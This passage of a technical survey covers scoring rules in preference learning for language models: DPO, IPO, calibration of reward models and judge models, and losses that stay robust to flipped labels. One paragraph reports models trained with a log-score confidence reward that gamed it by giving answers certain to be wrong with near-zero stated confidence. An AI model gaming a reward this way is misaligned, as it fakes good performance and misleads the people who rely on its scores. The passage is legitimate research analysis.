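The Brier score fits the close pairs best and the lopsided pair worst. Scores further down the table fit the lopsided pair better and the close pairs worse, as their weights on extreme decision thresholds would suggest. A developer who wants accurate forecasts where raters are divided would choose the Brier score, and one who cares more about clear-cut preferences would choose a score lower in the table. The model ranks A above B and B above C in every row, so the choice makes no difference to a developer who only needs the ranking.

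The link also affects the forecasts here. IPO combines the Brier score with a linear link, and its best fit gives forecasts of 0.68 for the close pairs and 0.87 for A over C. With the Brier score and a logistic link, the forecast for A over C was 0.82.

The mix of pairs in the dataset affects θ about as much as the choice of scoring rule does. If comparisons of A with C become twice as common, θ under the log score rises from 0.86 to 1.01, a change slightly larger than the gap between the Brier and exponential fits. A developer who dislikes the compromise can therefore collect or reweight comparisons instead of changing the loss.

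Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a character trigram model, which predicts each letter from the two before it, to English words mixed with 12 per cent French and German words. The model is too simple to fit all the data, and minimising the log score made it spread probability over the rare foreign words and do worse on common English ones. A second model had a worse log score, 12.26 against 11.25, but did better on a gentler loss, log log(1/q). Samples from the second model included "to", "the", "not" and "of", while samples from the first included "brappost" and "hild". The gentler loss is not proper in general, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that it becomes proper when the choice is restricted to calibrated candidates. A candidate is calibrated if the outcomes to which it gives a certain probability have that probability on average.

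### When no set of rewards fits the raters

No reward model can fit the three-response example exactly, because the raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, even though their preferences contain no cycle. Even with the fixed spacing removed, a model that could assign any three rewards would still space them evenly and reach the same compromise, because the two close pairs have the same preference probability. A larger network would not improve the fit for the same reason.

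Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure. Let f(A, B) be the log-odds that raters prefer A to B. For any three responses, they add the log-odds around the triangle:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A).

If f is a difference of rewards, the rewards cancel and the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.94 ≈ −2.13. The triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over randomly drawn triples. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

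They then bound DPO's excess log loss, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. For the best model in a given class, the excess is at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects how well the network approximates the best-fitting rewards, and shrinks as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which a larger network cannot reduce. With a finite dataset, the bound has two more terms, which account for the network's flexibility and random variation in the sample.

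In the three-response example, if the data come from drawing two of the three responses independently and with equal probability, the curl term in the bound is 0.042, while the true excess is 0.022. The theory also gives a lower bound for forecasts that stay between 0.05 and 0.95, but here it is only about 0.0004. The sampling term is also large, at 0.045 with rewards clipped to between −2 and 2, 60,000 comparisons and 95 per cent confidence. The bounds show that the loss has a floor and where it comes from, but they are too loose to predict a real model's loss.

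Wills and colleagues analyse only the logistic loss. Their test for whether rewards can fit the raters also applies to every other score with a logistic link, because all of them have the log-odds as their population minimiser. The size of the penalty can differ between these scores, because the constant in their bound depends on the curvature of the logistic loss, which never exceeds one quarter, whereas the curvature of the exponential loss has no upper limit. The test changes with a different link, since IPO's targets can be non-additive even when raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

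Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, address the same problem without using rewards. They prove that no Bradley–Terry model can fit some preferences, so more data does not necessarily bring a model closer to what raters want. Their method uses single responses that raters have marked as good or bad, and estimates the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two groups. A family of Bregman losses share the same target, the distribution of good responses, and require no model of how people compare two responses. The method assumes that the share of good responses is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely if some prompts are harder than others. Its target also differs from DPO's, so its results cannot isolate the effect of a scoring rule.

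### When the language model is the constraint

A language model may be unable to express raters' rewards even if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. DPO's derivation solves for the best of all possible language models, but training can reach only those that the network's parameters allow. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO selects the rewards, among those the reachable models can express, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This is the log-score case of the general result by Dawid and colleagues.

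The weights can lead to a bad outcome even with unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses, whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ. The model gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1 respectively, and starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely. Raters prefer the middle response to the worst one 73 per cent of the time, and the model can fit that preference only by raising θ. If comparisons between these two dominate the dataset, DPO makes the best response less likely than it was before training.

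Changing the scoring rule does not prevent the reversal. Close to the reference model, scores that share a link differ only in scale, so the first step goes in the same direction under each. In this example, the fit goes in the wrong direction under the log, Brier and exponential scores once comparisons of the middle response with the worst are about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two kinds. When they are ten times as common, the fitted βθ is 0.43 under the Brier score, 0.40 under the log score and 0.39 under the exponential score with β halved. With β = 1, fitting with the log score lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.90.

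The older two-stage pipeline avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate, because it then searches for the reachable language model with the best balance of reward and penalty. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, keeps the log score and enlarges the model by adding an adjustable number to the reward of each response in the training data. A separate penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that would not affect the language model in the two-stage pipeline, at least near the reference model. The numbers can then account for what the language model cannot express, which would otherwise distort the fit.

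Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO, 31.7 per cent after IPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 per cent, IPO 47.2 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0 per cent. In both settings, adding the auxiliary numbers to DPO raised accuracy more than replacing DPO with IPO, which changes both the link and the score. The theory behind AuxDPO applies to models that stay close to the reference model, so these results do not prove that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy.

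### Fitting the target from the other side

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, trace another difference between DPO and RLHF to the direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both methods aim at the same optimal model π\*. RLHF's objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π\*), where π is the model being trained. Ji and colleagues prove that a generalised DPO, which compares many sampled responses at once and uses graded labels from a reward model, minimises the forward divergence, KL(π\* ‖ π). Both divergences are zero only when π = π\*, so the direction matters only if the language model cannot represent π\*. Ji and colleagues argue that it usually cannot, because a language model generates responses token by token, whereas π\* reweights whole responses by their rewards.

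In a standard example from statistics, the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single bell curve. Minimising the forward divergence gives a curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, which covers both peaks but is highest where the target has almost no probability. Minimising the reverse divergence gives a curve that closely matches one peak and ignores the other. Ji and colleagues consider the second behaviour better for generating text, since most of the model's responses would then be ones that π\* also favours. However, the responses would also be less varied.

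Ji and colleagues' method, EXO (efficient exact optimization), minimises the reverse divergence without reinforcement learning. Changing the scoring rule within DPO could not achieve this, because the excess loss of a proper score is always the gap, measured at the true probability, between a convex curve and its tangent at the forecast, and no convex curve yields the reverse divergence. EXO therefore needs a graded target for each comparison instead of a bare label. For ordinary preference pairs, it creates this target by giving the winner a probability of 1 − ε and the loser ε.

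This substitution moves the optimum. Averaging EXO's pairwise loss over raters and setting the derivative to zero gives an optimal margin of

(2p − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is IPO's target multiplied by a constant. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.01 the margin is 2.76, twice DPO's 1.39. On preference pairs, then, EXO and DPO have different targets at the same β, even if the language model can represent both.

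In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the same β for both methods, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones 55 per cent of the time, and DPO's 30.5 per cent of the time. The larger target margins could explain part of that gap. The versions that learn from a reward model are a fairer comparison, because their graded labels give both methods the same target. EXO won 64 per cent of the time in that comparison, and DPO 41 per cent. In a separate test on film reviews, raising the number of sampled responses per prompt from four to eight worsened DPO's trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, while EXO's results began to converge. Ji and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to the forward divergence, which spreads probability between the target's peaks.

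## Calibration of the learned preference probabilities

A model that cannot match every preference probability may still produce forecasts that people can read as frequencies. If the model is calibrated, the first response wins 80 per cent of the time among all the pairs given a forecast of 0.8, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy on each pair, because the pairs given 0.8 could be an equal mix of pairs with p = 0.7 and pairs with p = 0.9.

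The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Preference datasets usually list the winner first, which would make every label the same. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore includes every pair in both orders.

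A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If the first response is preferred in half of the test pairs, a model that forecasts 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score steps of reasoning, also warns that binned measures can reward a model for always returning the average. A useful model also needs sharpness, meaning forecasts far from 0.5.

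### Two parts of the expected loss

Every proper score combines the two qualities. Group the pairs by their forecast q, and let c be the share of each group in which the first response wins. Within a group, the expected loss is the loss of forecasting c plus the excess for stating q instead, which is the gap between curve and tangent in Savage's representation. For the Brier score this gives

E[(y − q)²] = E[(c − q)²] + E[c(1 − c)],

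where y is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The term E[(c − q)²] measures miscalibration. The term E[c(1 − c)] falls as the groups' frequencies move towards 0 or 1, so it measures how sharp the forecasts would be after correction. The log score splits in the same way, into the Kullback–Leibler divergence between c and q and the entropy of c.

A model's loss can fall while its calibration worsens. Suppose raters favour the better response 95 per cent of the time in half the pairs and 55 per cent of the time in the others. Early in training, the model can tell which response is better but not how strongly raters favour it. Later, it separates the clear pairs from the close ones but exaggerates the difference between them.

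| Forecasts for the better response | ECE | Brier loss | Part due to miscalibration | Log loss | Part due to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for every pair | 0 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 0.99 for clear pairs, 0.65 for close ones | 0.07 | 0.153 | 0.006 | 0.475 | 0.031 |

Both losses improve, although the model has gone from perfect calibration to an ECE of 0.07.

### Why overfitted models are overconfident

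If a model has memorised its training pairs, each with one vote, larger margins keep lowering the log loss on those pairs even when they worsen forecasts on new pairs. For example, a model might rank every training pair and 80 per cent of new pairs correctly, with the same size of margin on every pair.

| Margin | Forecast | Log loss, training pairs | Log loss, new pairs | Brier loss, new pairs | ECE, new pairs |
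|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.197 | 0.19 |

The model's accuracy on held-out pairs is the same in every row. Its log loss on those pairs doubles, while its Brier loss rises by less than a quarter, so a developer who monitors only the Brier loss sees less sign of the problem.

Training with the Brier score and a logistic link slows the growth of the margins but does not reverse it. In the earlier calculation for a single vote, the margins after 1,000 units of time correspond to forecasts of 0.999 under the log score and 0.989 under the Brier score. Both forecasts are far too high if the true probability is 0.8.

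### When minimising a proper loss is enough

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model, contrary to what many practitioners believe. It also shows that a model is calibrated if no simple adjustment to its outputs would lower the loss. For example, if forecasts of 0.9 come true only 80 per cent of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers any strictly proper loss.

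To make this precise, Błasiok and colleagues allow only gentle adjustments, which replace q with q + η(q), where η has a slope between −1 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected loss that any such adjustment achieves. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, smCE, which is the largest value of E[(y − q)η(q)] over functions η with the same limit on slope and with values between −1 and 1. For the squared loss they prove that

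smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE.

If no gentle adjustment to the predicted probabilities could lower the expected Brier loss by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. Unlike ECE, this measure needs no bins and does not jump when forecasts shift slightly. The log score has a similar bound, but the adjustments apply to the margin instead of the probability.

The result extends to every proper loss that meets a smoothness condition, which requires that the loss's weight on decision thresholds never come close to zero. The log, Brier, spherical and exponential scores all satisfy it, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. They still differ in which miscalibration they penalize most. The log score puts extra weight near 0 and 1, so it penalizes errors there more heavily during training.

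The condition applies to the loss on the whole population, but training lowers the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets exactly, was poorly calibrated, while networks trained on massive datasets are often well calibrated. By the same reasoning, a single pass through the preference data should help calibration. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves that regularisation, by penalising the squared size of the parameters, also leads to calibrated models in some settings.

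A model can reach the global minimum of a proper loss and still be miscalibrated if it cannot express the adjustment its forecasts need. In an example by Błasiok and colleagues, half the cases have label 0 and a feature x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have label 1 and x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below x = −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, which reaches about 0.81 at x = 1. The label is 1 in half the cases where the model forecasts a probability between 0.5 and 0.81, and in every case where it forecasts more than 0.81.

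Reward models and DPO face a similar restriction, however large the network. A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. If an adjustment applies the same function to every margin, in general only multiplication by a constant preserves this sum. In the earlier example of three responses that no rewards could fit, the best forecasts under the log score were 0.70 for the pairs with p = 0.60 and 0.85 for the pair with p = 0.95. The ECE in this example is 0.10 under both the log and Brier scores, 0.11 under the exponential score with β halved, and 0.12 under SBA with λ = 0.5. A judge model that reads both responses together and outputs a probability does not have this restriction.

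Hinge and symmetric losses fail for a different reason, which is that the preference probabilities can't be recovered from their optima. A fully trained hinge model gives every pair a margin of 1 or −1. In the example with frequencies of 0.95 and 0.55, the best correction forecasts 0.75 for every pair, which makes the model calibrated but unable to tell clear pairs from close ones. For a symmetric loss, φ(v) + φ(−v) = K, and the expected loss is (2p − 1)φ(v) + (1 − p)K. For any p above one half, this is lowest where φ is lowest, so the optimal margin doesn't depend on how far p is above one half. The same property makes these losses robust to some wrong labels.

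### Measured calibration of reward models and DPO

*RewardUQ* tests four kinds of model, all trained with the log score. Three are reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. The fourth is DPO, whose forecasts come from implicit rewards averaged over 20 versions of the network with random parts switched off. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but DPO was tested only up to 4 billion. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, all four typically had an ECE below 0.10.

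These figures are probably better than those of an untuned model, because *RewardUQ* kept only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For DPO, the selected β was always 0.01, the smallest of the three values tried. Small models gave probabilities close to 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they departed from it. Larger models were more accurate but also more overconfident, which partly offset their accuracy gains in a ranking that penalised confident errors.

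*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined published reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. It converted the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in those two weakest areas because small errors can ruin an answer. They also prove that calibration at picking the best response does not imply calibration on pairs, or the reverse, so these results do not show how well the models are calibrated on pairs.

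Neither benchmark result shows whether a forecast of 0.7 for a particular pair means that 70 per cent of raters agree. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) apply this stricter standard to a group of reward functions. For each pair, the share of functions that score a response higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it. Their error measure is the average squared difference between the two shares. This is the whole excess Brier loss, not just the miscalibration term, so forecasting 0.5 everywhere would score badly. They prove that a group whose size is proportional to 1/ε can reduce this error to ε. In experiments, their groups had a lower error than the best possible single reward function, but they treat a single function as voting entirely for one response, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model can assign any probability.

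### Brier against log rewards for judge models

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared Brier and log training on preference labels. They used reinforcement learning to train two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to read a pair of responses, reason about them and write down the probability that raters prefer the second. The training data were 50,000 prompts with one label each. The Brier reward was 1 − (q − y)², where q is the probability the model wrote down and y is 1 if the label favors the second response and 0 otherwise. The log reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The researchers clipped the models' probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the log reward finite.

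The judges' test set had 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. The next table compares the trained judges with the original models. The original models' probabilities came either from their internal scores for the two answers or from an estimate they wrote after reasoning. Temperature scaling is applied after training and divides the internal scores by a constant fitted on separate data.

| Model | Method | ECE | Squared error against ten-label average | Agreement with majority |
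|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Original, internal scores | 0.129 | 0.116 | 81% |
| Gemma | Original, written estimate | 0.087 | 0.107 | 79% |
| Gemma | Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 81% |
| Gemma | Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Gemma | Log reward | 0.114 | 0.093 | 85% |
| Qwen | Original, internal scores | 0.210 | 0.178 | 74% |
| Qwen | Original, written estimate | 0.169 | 0.157 | 72% |
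| Qwen | Temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.117 | 74% |
| Qwen | Brier reward | 0.102 | 0.089 | 86% |
| Qwen | Log reward | 0.147 | 0.119 | 82% |

The Brier reward outperformed the log reward on all three measures for both models. Li and colleagues think that the log score's heavy penalties for confident errors made training unstable. On Gemma, though, the gains came from sharper forecasts. Neither reward lowered the ECE below that of the original model's written estimates, and the log reward raised it.

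The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which adopted a random persona for each judgment. The main results have no error bars. On 1,000 pairs labelled by three human experts, the difference between the rewards was small. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority of experts 73.2 per cent of the time after Brier training and 73.6 per cent after log training. The Qwen judge agreed 73.0 per cent of the time after Brier training and 71.6 per cent after log training.

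Brier's advantage may also not carry over to DPO. These judges write their probabilities as text, so their training lacks the logistic link that limits the log score's gradient in reward models and DPO. Changing a wrong forecast from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the log reward from −2.3 to −6.9, while the Brier reward falls only from 0.19 to 0.002. Under the log score, confident errors therefore affect these judges' training more severely than they would affect reward models or DPO.

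Scoring-rule rewards can fail badly when the model also controls the event it forecasts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes models trained to answer mathematics questions and state their confidence. In four sets of results with the log score as the reward, expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.005, but the models answered at most 0.15 per cent of questions correctly. A model can earn a near-perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero.

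*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that adding a point for a correct answer removes the incentive to choose a certainly wrong answer over an uncertain one under the Brier score, but not under the log score. If a model honestly reports the probability p that its answer is correct, its expected Brier-based reward is p², which always rises with p. Its expected log-based reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and negative until p reaches about 0.65, so a certainly wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an answer with an even chance of being right. Judges of preference pairs avoid this problem because they cannot influence the raters' labels.

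### Changing the loss or rescaling the outputs

Temperature scaling corrects calibration without retraining. In the overfitting example, dividing a margin of 5 by 3.6 restores the correct forecast of 0.8. Dividing every margin by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores higher, so it can lower the miscalibration part of the loss but cannot help the model separate pairs it confuses. Li and colleagues' results fit this account. Temperature scaling gave Gemma the lowest ECE in the table but left its agreement with the majority six percentage points below the Brier-trained judge's. On Qwen, training with the Brier reward was better on every measure.

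Temperature scaling divides all of a reward model's rewards by a constant, so the result is still a reward model. A more flexible correction might improve the forecasts further, but the corrected margins would generally no longer be differences between rewards. Rescaling also affects later reinforcement learning, where halving every reward is equivalent to doubling β. *PEBS* (2026), which rescales rewards separately for each rater, similarly notes that such corrections leave accuracy on pairs unchanged but alter the gradient used to train the language model.

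For DPO, dividing the margins by T after training is the same as computing them with β/T instead of β. This changes the predicted preference probabilities but leaves the language model unchanged. If overfitting has made the odds of a response a million times too high, rescaling can correct the preference probability, but the model will still produce that response just as often. Correcting the model's behaviour requires a change to the training, such as a different loss, a larger β or fewer steps.

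### Where to put the costs of errors

A developer may also want to change the loss because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that, in the earlier decision about replacing response B with response A, wrongly replacing B is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, so the threshold for a calibrated forecast q is 0.8. Instead of applying that threshold, the developer can give labels that favour B four times the weight in the log loss. The trained model then outputs q/(q + 4(1 − q)), which crosses one half at q = 0.8, so a threshold of one half leads to the same decisions.

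Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that weighting the training loss by the user's costs can give different results from applying those costs later through a threshold, because the loss also affects what the model learns. The "preferences" in the title are these costs, not preference pairs. Regularisation pulls the model's outputs together, and a weighted loss may do too little to keep two kinds of case apart. If the model doesn't learn the distinction, a threshold chosen later can't restore it.

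Gans compares two approaches: training with a strictly proper loss and applying the user's costs afterwards, or building those costs into the loss. Gans models training as a choice of how informative the forecasts will be, balancing a lower expected loss against a cost of learning. This cost represents regularisation, limited data or limited capacity, and is the same for both losses. Gans also assumes that building the user's costs into the loss reduces the value of extra information, and that one model's forecasts are always at least as informative as the other's. Under these assumptions, the first approach is at least as good for every decision about a yes-or-no outcome, provided the user acts optimally on the forecast. Building the costs into the model can be better when working with probabilities takes too much mental effort.

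Gans shows that, for the weighted log loss, the assumption about the value of information holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 0.25 satisfy it but weights of 4 and 1 don't, even though the ratio is the same. But the smaller weights also weaken the whole loss relative to regularisation, so part of the lost information may be due to scale.

Gans notes that the choice among proper losses can matter for the same reason. If the Brier score is scaled so that its curve bends as sharply as the log score's at a probability of one half, the log score's curve bends more sharply everywhere else. By Gans's argument, training with the log score should therefore give forecasts at least as informative as training with the Brier score. Li and colleagues' judges instead had higher agreement and lower squared error under the Brier reward. Gans assumes that the cost of learning does not depend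 on the loss, but that assumption fails here if the log reward did make training unstable.

### Calibrated rewards and calibrated answers

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use "calibrated" in another sense in *Cal-DPO* (calibrated direct preference optimization). They call a language model calibrated if the log ratio of its probability for a response to the reference model's probability for that response equals the response's true reward divided by β. DPO constrains only the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, and they want to fix the absolute level of each. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses fell below zero, meaning the model became less likely to produce them than before training.

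True rewards are usually unknown, so Cal-DPO adds squared penalties to the log loss, pulling the log ratio towards 1/(2β) for the preferred response and −1/(2β) for the other. These targets are the same whether raters split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. For an isolated pair with p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the two log ratios differ by 5.8. Xiao and colleagues convert this difference into a preference probability with the logistic function, without multiplying by β, which gives a forecast of 0.997. Cal-DPO can therefore keep preferred responses likely, as intended, while making the preference forecasts badly miscalibrated.

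Calibration can also refer to a language model's confidence in its own answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that DPO fits preference probabilities rather than the probability of producing an output, and argues that DPO makes models overconfident in the outputs raters prefer. If most raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, a model with perfectly calibrated preference forecasts will still favour that answer.

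## Mislabelled preferences

If three raters in ten prefer the weaker of two responses, the raters genuinely disagree, and a preference model should learn that a rater prefers the stronger response with probability 0.7. But a rater who prefers the first response and clicks on the second by mistake has mislabelled the pair, and the model should learn the preference the rater meant to record. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling as a two-stage process in which raters form preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and then distraction or tampering reverses some of the recorded labels.

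The labels alone do not distinguish real disagreement among raters from labelling errors. If votes on a pair split 74 to 26, raters may have disagreed in that proportion, or they may have split 90 to 10 before errors reversed one label in five. Collecting more votes only makes the 74 per cent estimate more precise. Every remedy therefore relies on an assumption about the errors, such as a known error rate or a link between errors and features of the responses.

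### What random flips do to the optimum

Suppose errors reverse each label independently with probability ε, the flip rate, which is below one half. The recorded label favours the first response if the rater preferred it and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred the second and a flip did occur. The recorded preference probability is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Given unlimited data and a flexible model, every strictly proper score has its optimum at 0.74, because that is the true frequency of the recorded labels. With the logistic link, the optimal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05 under the log score, the Brier score and SBA, so changing the score does not protect against mislabelling.

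| True p | Recorded p, ε = 0.2 | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The recorded log-odds cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. In DPO with β = 0.1, the flips reduce the optimal change in odds for the pair with p = 0.9 from a factor of 3.5 billion to about 35,000.

Label flips don't change the sign of the optimal margin for each compared pair, but they shrink large margins more than small ones, which can reverse the order of two responses that raters never compare directly. Suppose A's true reward is 4 above C's and B's is 3 above C's. Raters compare A with C directly, but B is linked to C only through comparisons with two intermediate responses, in three steps of 1 each. If each label is flipped with probability 0.2, A's fitted lead over C is 1.32. Each step of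 1 shrinks to 0.57, so B's fitted lead over C is 1.71, and the model wrongly ranks B above A. Every strictly proper score with a logistic link produces this error, because rewards can match all four recorded probabilities exactly.

With IPO's linear link, by contrast, random flips shrink every target by the same factor, from 2p − 1 to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). This has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε.

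### When a convex loss fails

If the model is not flexible, a few flips can do much more damage. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied convex losses that fall towards zero as the margin grows, such as the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they constructed four examples that a linear classifier can get entirely right. With flips, the linear classifier that minimises the loss gets two of the four wrong. Neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents this.

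The construction also works for a linear reward model with two features. Each example becomes the difference in features between the preferred response and the other response, and the margin is a weighted sum of the two differences. With a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.8 for all four pairs. For one version of the data, the log score is lowest at weights of 1.49 and 6.76.

| Pair | Feature difference | Forecast that the preferred response wins |
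|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | (1, 0) | 0.82 |
| "Penalizer" (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.47 |
| "Puller" | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.67 |

Weights of 69 and 0 would give the correct forecast of 0.8 for the last three pairs. But they would give the first pair a margin of 69, so each flipped label on that pair would worsen the log score by 69. The fit therefore keeps the first weight small and raises the second, which improves the forecast for the puller but puts the forecasts for the penalizers on the wrong side of 0.5.

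A bounded score limits the loss from one wrong label. With the Brier score and logistic link, the weights of 69 and 0 have a total excess loss of 0.04, whereas any weights that misrank the penalizers have at least 0.18. The global minimum therefore ranks all four pairs correctly. Training can miss this minimum and lose the benefit. Gradient descent with small steps from zero stops at a local minimum near weights of 1.6 and 6.2, where the penalizers still have a forecast of 0.48. The choice of score matters here only because the model is restricted.

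Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, show that the model class matters more than the convex loss in the failure Long and Servedio found, though many later papers attributed it to convex losses. They first extend the failure to proper losses that treat the two labels differently. With the same data and losses, they find that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers recover the correct noisy probability at every flip rate, and a decision tree does so in a single step. In their toy experiments with four proper losses, linear classifiers fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the hardest versions of the data under all four. In the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), they attribute the failure to linear separators. Long and Servedio had already pointed to the reason, which is that a linear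 model must choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, while a flexible model can give every example the same low confidence.

The full failure is unlikely in preference training, because a language model learns its own features and is much more flexible than a two-feature linear model. The earlier example with A, B and C shows a milder form that a larger network cannot fix, because the margins must still be differences between rewards.

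### Losses whose minimiser survives flips

A symmetric loss, for which φ(v) + φ(−v) = K, avoids the problem. With flips at rate ε, the expected loss on a pair whose clean label has margin v is

(1 − ε)φ(v) + εφ(−v) = (1 − ε)φ(v) + ε(K − φ(v)) = (1 − 2ε)φ(v) + εK.

Label flips multiply the average loss over the data by a positive constant and add another constant, so they don't change which model has the lowest average loss. This holds for any model, including Long and Servedio's linear classifier. With the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^v), gradient descent with small steps from zero ranks all four of their pairs correctly at any flip rate below one half.

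Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that every loss splits uniquely, up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label. For two classes, the symmetric part is half of φ(v) − φ(−v), and the other part is half of φ(v) + φ(−v). The symmetric part of the log score is −v/2. This is a multiple of the "unhinged" loss, 1 − v, which is the only convex symmetric loss apart from constants. The symmetric part of the Brier score with a logistic link is the sigmoid loss.

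This split explains the calculations above. Random flips multiply the part that depends on the label by 1 − 2ε and leave the label-blind part unchanged. For the log score, the label-blind part grows roughly like |v|/2, which limits the margin. Flips make this part relatively stronger, so the optimal margin shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. For a symmetric loss, the label-blind part is constant.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPO, a preference-training method that applies a symmetric loss, either the sigmoid loss or the ramp loss, to DPO's margin. For a margin v, the ramp loss is ½ − v/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

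Nishimori and colleagues also consider errors that depend on which response raters truly prefer. Suppose errors reverse labels favouring the first response at one rate and labels favouring the second at another. Swapping the two responses and the label leaves the loss unchanged, so they imagine making this swap in a random half of the pairs. They conclude that the noise is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average rate across all pairs. For example, if the first response is truly better in 80 per cent of pairs, and errors reverse none of those labels but half of the others, the average rate is 10 per cent.

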